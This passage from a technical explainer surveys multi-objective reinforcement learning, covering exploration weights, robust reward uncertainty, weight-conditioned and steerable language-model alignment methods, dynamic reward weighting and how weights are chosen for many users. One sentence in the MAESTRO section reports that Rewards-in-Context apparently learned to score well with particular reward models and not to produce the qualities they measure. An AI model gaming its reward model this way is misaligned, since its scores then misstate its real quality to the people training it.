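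A second term, with weight α, rewards the robot for acting randomly. In a test with a point moving in a box, skills learned with a small α moved the point far in different directions but left large areas unexplored. A large α made the skills hard to tell apart. The researchers chose 0.1 by experiment. The robots learned to run, hop and flip, and some skills scored well on the standard task rewards, even though the robots had never received those rewards. The researchers suggested that people could choose among finished skills, but didn't test this.

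### Acting without finding out

An agent may have to act without any chance to learn which reward is right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019) assume the designer has a list of possible reward functions and a probability for each. One example is a vehicle whose users differ in how they rank speed, safety and comfort. They use no human comparisons and no exploration bonus.

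If the aim is the highest expected return, the agent can train on the average of the possible rewards. For the delivery robot, this again means choosing the policy that is best at the average weight.

The alternative is to maximise the return under the worst possible reward. The paper illustrates the difference with a choice among positions 0 to 20, where the goal is equally likely to be at 0 or at any position from 11 to 20. The penalty is the squared distance to the goal. Position 14 has the smallest average penalty, and position 10 has the smallest worst-case penalty. (The paper gives 16 and 11, which don't match its own definition of the reward.)

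Training against whichever reward is currently worst makes the agent switch between 0 and 20 instead of finding position 10. If the agent chooses 0, the worst goal is 20, so it moves to 20, and then the worst goal is 0. Multipliers can cause the same kind of switching. Fictitious play fixes this by having each side respond to the average of the other's past choices. The averages settle on a "least favourable" set of probabilities for the rewards, and the agent then trains on the rewards weighted by these probabilities.

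The method therefore finds weights automatically, but they reflect caution rather than anyone's preferences. It worked for a point moving through a plane with nine uncertain zones. When a simulated car had to cross the same plane, neither this method nor the simpler baseline solved the task.

### Setting the bonus automatically

Several recent methods adjust the exploration weight during training. The closest to RUNE is UBP2, from Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*. It learns a model of the environment, uses it to imagine possible trajectories, and scores each one by

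predicted return + λ_r × (uncertainty about the reward) + λ_d × (uncertainty about what will happen) + λ_q × (uncertainty about the value of the final state)

The agent takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again. The program has three exploration weights instead of one, and it adjusts each by comparing the current policy with a slowly updated copy. A weight rises when the current policy's actions are less uncertain than the copy's and falls when they are more uncertain. Each weight thus acts like the multiplier of a constraint, with the copy's uncertainty as the threshold. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) had also used a constraint to tune an exploration bonus, for tasks with a known reward.

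UBP2 plans with these bonuses only while more labels are available, and then switches to an ordinary learned policy. This avoids a weakness of RUNE's schedule, which can keep rewarding uncertain behaviour after the last label, when there is no more feedback to correct the reward model.

On Meta-World, again with a scripted teacher and one objective, UBP2 succeeded earlier on most tasks than either non-planning methods or a planner without the bonuses. The comparison with the planner is good evidence that the bonuses help, but it doesn't show that automatic weights are better than well-chosen fixed ones.

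Other methods assume that the agent receives the true task reward:

- Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate weight for each state. The weight rises where a large bonus tends to come before high task returns. In two grid-world tasks that involved opening doors, most weights fell close to their minimum by the end of training.
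- *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the weight along an S-shaped curve as a team's return rises. It argues that no fixed weight suits both tasks with frequent rewards and tasks with rare ones.
- *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) handles several bonuses at once and changes their weights within an episode. Testing every combination by hand quickly becomes impossible, since five values for each of six bonuses make 15,625 combinations.

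These methods still have settings that someone must choose, such as the fixed 0.001 by which Nguyen and Nguyen multiply every learned weight. Their method also needs some task reward to learn from. In a large empty room where the agent got no reward until it reached the goal, the weights hardly moved from their starting values.

These methods would face another difficulty with human comparisons, because the task return would be a prediction. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives a familiar street a very high reward. The robot's predicted return rises, and a method that responds to returns reduces exploration, even though the robot may never have tried the better canal path. The mistake could last because people would have few clips of that path to judge.

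## Can the choice of weights be left until after training, or changed during it?

A delivery company may have neither weights nor thresholds when training starts. It can still train one robot for every possible weighting and choose later, or use a formula to adjust the weights during training.

### One policy for all weights

A weight-conditioned policy takes the weight vector as an input, along with the current state. Training usually works like this:

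1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random weight vector w.
2. The agent acts with w as an input, while a second network predicts the return on each objective separately.
3. For each action, the program estimates the advantage on every objective, adds these up using w, and updates the policy.

A single network is trained on many weightings, so learning to avoid kerbs under one weighting also helps under the others. Every update still maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, so a fully trained delivery robot would switch between A, B and C as the weights change, but would never use D.

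The operator can change the weights at any moment without retraining. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a Tetris experiment in which all the weight was switched to rotating pieces halfway through a game. After a short delay, the agent rotated pieces much more often.

*PD-MORL* (2022) uses a single network of this kind for continuous robot control. Because weights and results don't always correspond, it also fits a function that maps the weights onto the solutions found so far. *COLA* (Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a shared internal representation so that the network doesn't relearn the same things for each weighting. Other methods, such as LEMUR, keep separate policies. *Multi-Policy Pareto Front Tracking Based Online and Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues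 for this approach on the grounds that users' preferences are very hard to quantify.

### Does the agent follow the weights?

A network can take the weights as input without its output depending on them, and the usual scores may not show this. De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared a weight-conditioned agent with an ordinary PPO agent without weight inputs. They ran the conditioned agent with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors and measured the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return.

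| Game | Hypervolume without weight input | Hypervolume with weight input | Correlations for the three objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Team battle game | 1.33 | 0.37 | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |

In two of the three games, the agent that could not be steered had the higher hypervolume. The correlations also show that an agent can be steerable on one objective but not another. In Snake, a higher weight on one objective correlated with a lower return on it, and the researchers suspect that the design of that reward caused this.

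Even a perfect agent need not have correlations of 1, because the other two weights vary at the same time. A strongly negative correlation is still a warning that the setting doesn't have the labeled effect.

In *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to follow weights given as input. Training pushes the policy's behaviour into the region of the Pareto front that matches those weights. In tasks with up to six objectives, the policy followed the weights significantly better than earlier methods and produced more varied solutions.

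### Two early methods for language models

Training a separate language model for every weighting takes a lot of compute. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, instead trains one model per objective from the same starting point and takes a weighted average of their parameters. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each parameter of the combined model is 0.8 times its value in the first model plus 0.2 times its value in the second.

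Averaged parameters don't necessarily produce a good compromise. Suppose the delivery robot had one network trained for speed (policy A) and one for economy (policy C). The average of the two networks has not itself been trained, so it might drive like policy B, or worse than any of the four policies. Bone Soups, a 2025 successor, trains its models on mixtures of the rewards, such as 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other, and then merges the models.

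Rewards-in-Context (2024) needs only one model. It scores example answers on each objective, writes the scores into the prompts, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. A user can then ask for an answer with particular scores. This requires a rule for turning weights into target scores. The model also learns to imitate answers instead of searching for better ones.

### Weights as targets

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Yang and colleagues', introduces a successor called MOC. MOC puts the weights at the start of the prompt and trains the model with PPO on the weighted sum of rewards. It also penalises the model when its average rewards are too far from the weights themselves, so the weights set a target for the rewards as well as how much of one to trade for another.

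This can change whether policy D is chosen. Suppose the robot's returns are divided by ten and the user asks for 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on economy. D scores 0.8 and 0.3, so its mean squared distance from the target is 0.005, while A's is 0.025. A's weighted sum is higher by 0.12, but D has the better total if the distance penalty is weighted more than six times as heavily as the sum.

The penalty can also count against good results. If the user asks for 0.5 on each, the same emphasis would rank a policy that scores exactly 0.5 on both above B, which scores 0.7 on both. He and colleagues accept that higher rewards are not always better when the aim is control. Their program keeps adjusting the balance between the sum and the penalty to find changes that improve both.

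On a language model with 7 billion parameters, MOC reached a hypervolume of 14.2 when the objectives were humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context, 6.1 for rewarded soups, and 6.8 for five models trained separately at fixed weights. The gap was much smaller for harmlessness and helpfulness, where MOC reached 10.2 and the others 8.9 to 9.3. MOC's results followed the order of the weights perfectly, but so did those of the five separate models.

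MOC also worked at weightings other than the eleven used in training, with no obvious loss of quality. Those eleven included both extremes, so each new weighting lay between two of them.

### Which weights should the model practise?

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found that the right way to draw the weights depends on the objectives. Drawing mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it produced a poor front for humour and helpfulness, where drawing more extreme weights was better.

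MAESTRO shifts the distribution of weightings during training towards those for which the model currently gets the least reward. It puts the weights in the prompt in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective.

Low reward doesn't always mean that more practice would help. A perfect delivery robot gets a reward of 7 at equal weights and 10 when only speed counts, so a rule that favours weights with low reward would keep training it at equal weights, where it has nothing left to gain. MAESTRO reduces this waste by limiting how concentrated the distribution over weights can become.

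Lee and colleagues compared how much computation different methods need to train a model with 7 billion parameters on two objectives. One of these methods, Panacea, builds the objectives' weights into the network's parameters instead of the prompt.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| One model for each of 11 weightings | 101.9 |
| Panacea | 20.4 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 |
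| Rewarded soups | 18.5 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 |

Training a model for a single fixed weighting took about 9.3 hours, so covering every weighting took no longer than covering one. The team reported hypervolume for three pairs of objectives, and MAESTRO had the highest on all three. When the team scored the same answers with different reward models, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did badly. It had apparently learned to score well with particular reward models instead of producing the qualities they were meant to measure.

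The trained model could also handle a pair of objectives it had not trained on. Changing the description in the prompt moved its answers over a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's range on the same prompts.

### Mixing adapters that trained together

LambdaMix goes back to mixing parameters, but trains the parts together. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, freeze the language model and give each objective an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. With weights λ₁ and λ₂, the model's parameters are

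original parameters + λ₁ × (adapter 1) + λ₂ × (adapter 2)

The mixed model writes a group of answers, and the program normalises each reward separately, as in GDPO. It then adds up the normalised rewards, weighted by the same λ₁ and λ₂, and updates both adapters. Each adapter therefore learns from answers that the two produced together, unlike in a rewarded soup.

The table shows results for the model Qwen3.5-9B at eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. "Range" is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest average scores. A reversal is a step at which raising an objective's weight lowered its score. There are 20 steps in total across the two objectives.

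| Method | Hypervolume | Range (helpful, harmless) | Reversals | Answers generated in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.87 | 1.93, 1.98 | 1 | 32,000 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.78 | 0.30, 0.38 | 5 | 32,000 |
| Averaging two trained adapters | 0.74 | 0.51, 0.73 | 4 | 64,000 |
| MOC | 0.71 | 0.19, 0.15 | 10 | not given |

When Karouzos and Aletras tested MOC, its scores moved the wrong way as often as the right way, whereas He and colleagues had reported a perfect order. Karouzos and Aletras rebuilt MOC on GRPO and used a different model, so the original might have done better.

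Their results for weights in the prompt also look much worse than MAESTRO's. One possible reason is that their prompts gave only short labels such as "pku_helpfulness", without descriptions. Lee and colleagues found that leaving out the descriptions made their own model worse at extreme weights. Neither paper tested the other's method.

On two other Qwen models, LambdaMix also had the highest hypervolume of the methods tested, but on Olmo 3 7B it scored lower than a method that chooses between separately trained adapters. In a mathematics task with formatting rules, increasing the weight on accuracy raised the largest Qwen model's accuracy from 47 to 95 per cent but lowered its compliance with the rules from 98 to 75 per cent.

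The two-adapter design accounts for nearly half of the lead over putting the weights in the prompt, even without training on different weights. When Karouzos and Aletras kept both the mixture and the reward weights at one half throughout training, the hypervolume was still 0.82, higher than any rival method's. But this version could hardly be steered, with ranges of 0.12 and 0.17. Varying only the mixture or only the reward weights didn't help much either.

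The weights control average scores better than they control the scores of single answers. In one example about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 with no weight on helpfulness to 5.8 at equal weights, then rose to 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

A program can also apply the weights while the model writes. *MATO* (2026) keeps a separate set of next-word predictions for each preference and combines them according to the weights, adjusting the combination as the text develops. The paper reports that stating the weights to an untrained model gives good answers but poor control, whereas trained methods give smooth control but often worse answers.

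### Adjusting the weights during training

Dynamic reward weighting produces a single policy and uses a formula to adjust the emphasis during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two such formulas in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They tested them mainly on Qwen3-8B with mathematics problems, where the objectives were accuracy, brevity and clear reasoning.

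**Hypervolume-guided weighting** starts from weights that a person has chosen. After each update, the program measures the model on validation problems and calculates ΔHV, the amount by which the new result enlarges the hypervolume of the best results so far. It then multiplies the total reward by

0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(ΔHV)

This factor is 0.5 when nothing has improved and approaches 2 after a large improvement. Despite the name, the relative weights never change. Every answer in an update gets the same factor, so the formula only makes some updates count more than others. In the standard form of GRPO, even this effect disappears because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels any common factor.

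Lu and colleagues tried three sets of weights with each of three training algorithms. The formula improved the average on all three objectives in four of the nine cases and made at least one objective worse in the other five. One of the four improvements was with GRPO and may be due to chance.

**Gradient-based weighting** does change the weights, and doesn't ask anyone for them. For each objective, the program calculates the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve that objective fastest. It then computes

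Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

and multiplies the objective's weight by exp(ηIᵢ/μ), where η/μ sets the speed, before rescaling all the weights to sum to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others.

In the mathematics experiments, the weight on short answers soon fell to about 0.2, and accuracy gained most of the weight that short answers lost. The model had quickly learned to be brief, but its accuracy still needed to improve.

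The table gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the best checkpoints. The gradient rule used a decaying learning rate and no PPO-style clipping, and the baselines in the middle column apparently did the same. The last column comes from the hypervolume experiments, which used a constant learning rate.

| Algorithm | Gradient rule | Equal fixed weights | Equal fixed weights, constant rate |
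|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 650, 0.98 | 83.0%, 861, 0.96 | 83.2%, 687, 0.94 |
| REINFORCE | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.87 | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.85 | 79.8%, 872, 0.99 |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 701, 0.98 | 82.0%, 847, 0.94 | 82.0%, 720, 0.94 |

The gains over the middle column are fairly consistent. The gains over the last column are much smaller, and with REINFORCE the fixed weights gave shorter and clearer answers at almost the same accuracy. The choice of training settings mattered about as much as the choice of rule. The gradient rule also reached its best results about six updates sooner on average, out of roughly 70.

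Lu and colleagues extended the tests to algebra problems, secure database code and three other model families, and got similar results. But on two more models, shorter answers always meant lower accuracy, and neither formula helped much.

### Why a formula doesn't find what people want

In the robot example, the gradient rule moves the weight according to the objectives' slopes, which depend on the units used, and does not use customers' wishes. Suppose the robot chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, so that speed changes by 3 and economy by −6 for each unit of p. Each objective's score is its slope times the sum of the two slopes, −3. Speed scores 3 × (−3) = −9 and economy scores (−6) × (−3) = 18, so the weight moves to economy. Recording economy in units ten times larger changes the slopes to 3 and −0.6 and the scores to 7.2 and −1.44, so the weight moves to speed instead.

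All rewards in the mathematics experiments were 0 or 1, which limits the problem of units. But the rule still measures how much there is to gain from training on an objective, rather than how much a user cares about it. A user who cares most about short answers would get the same low weight on brevity as everybody else, because brevity is easy to learn. Hypervolume doesn't measure anyone's preferences either, since even D, which no weighted sum selects, increases it.

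These formulas are useful for deciding where to focus training when all the objectives can improve together. Lu and colleagues' two difficult models had reached the point where one objective could improve only at the expense of another. At that point, a person has to decide which objective may get worse.

### Someone still has to choose

One objection to weight-conditioned policies is that they only postpone the problem, because training doesn't provide a weight if the operator couldn't name one beforehand.

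The operator can watch policies A, B and C make deliveries and pick one, instead of guessing how a set of weights will affect behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues suggested much the same when they argued for keeping objectives separate. If the choice is bad, the operator can quickly switch to another policy without a new training run.

This works best with few objectives. With weights at intervals of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible weightings, three have 66 and five have 1,001. An operator can't watch 1,001 robots, so the program has to choose its questions well, as do the methods that infer one user's weights. Also, an operator who would have liked D never sees it.

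A system can also revise its choice of weights in response to people's reactions. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that already has policies for many trade-offs and starts with a default. After each task, the agent observes the user's reaction, such as a frown, works out which objective caused any displeasure, and switches to another policy. It can switch directly to the policy that seems best or move one step at a time along the Pareto front, which is slower but less startling for the user.

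The hard part is interpreting a frown. One formula in the proposal adjusts each objective by the strength of the reaction multiplied by the gap between the observed result and an ideal one. Suppose the ideal is 10 for both speed and economy. B misses both by 3, so a frown produces equal corrections and gives no indication of whether the robot should move towards A or C. The customer may also be frowning at something unrelated, such as the rain. Harland and colleagues suggest using the context and the user's history to interpret reactions, but they have not tested the proposal.

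They acknowledge that this kind of correction comes only after something has gone wrong, and may require an explanation or amends. Users also change their behaviour as they get to know a system, so the agent may always lag behind these changes.

### Who chooses when one system serves many people?

People don't have to agree on the weights if each person can have their own setting. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 customers put a weight of 0.9 on speed and 40 put 0.1. If the robot uses A for the 60 and C for the 40, every customer gets a delivery worth 9.1 to them, compared with 7 if everyone gets B. Harland and colleagues propose storing a profile for each user and starting new users on a default based on the average.

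If the company can run only one policy, it needs a rule for combining the customers' preferences. Averaging their weights gives speed a weight of 0.58, which selects B, whereas a majority vote between A and B would select A.

Averaging the weights people report gives them a reason to exaggerate. If 65 customers favoured speed and 35 economy, and all reported honestly, the average weight on speed would be 0.62 and the robot would use B. If the 65 all claimed a weight of 1, the average would rise to 0.685 and the robot would switch to A.

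Letting each person choose a setting doesn't resolve every conflict, because one person's choice can affect others. A customer who selects A drains the battery that the next customer needs. A chatbot user who puts no weight on harmlessness may get an answer that harms somebody else. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful answers and restrict them where necessary.

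Restricting the weights gives only partial protection, because a large enough benefit can still outweigh the penalty, as with the robot on the pavement. A developer who wants a firm limit needs a threshold on harm that applies at every setting of the weights. Users could then choose freely among the policies that meet it.
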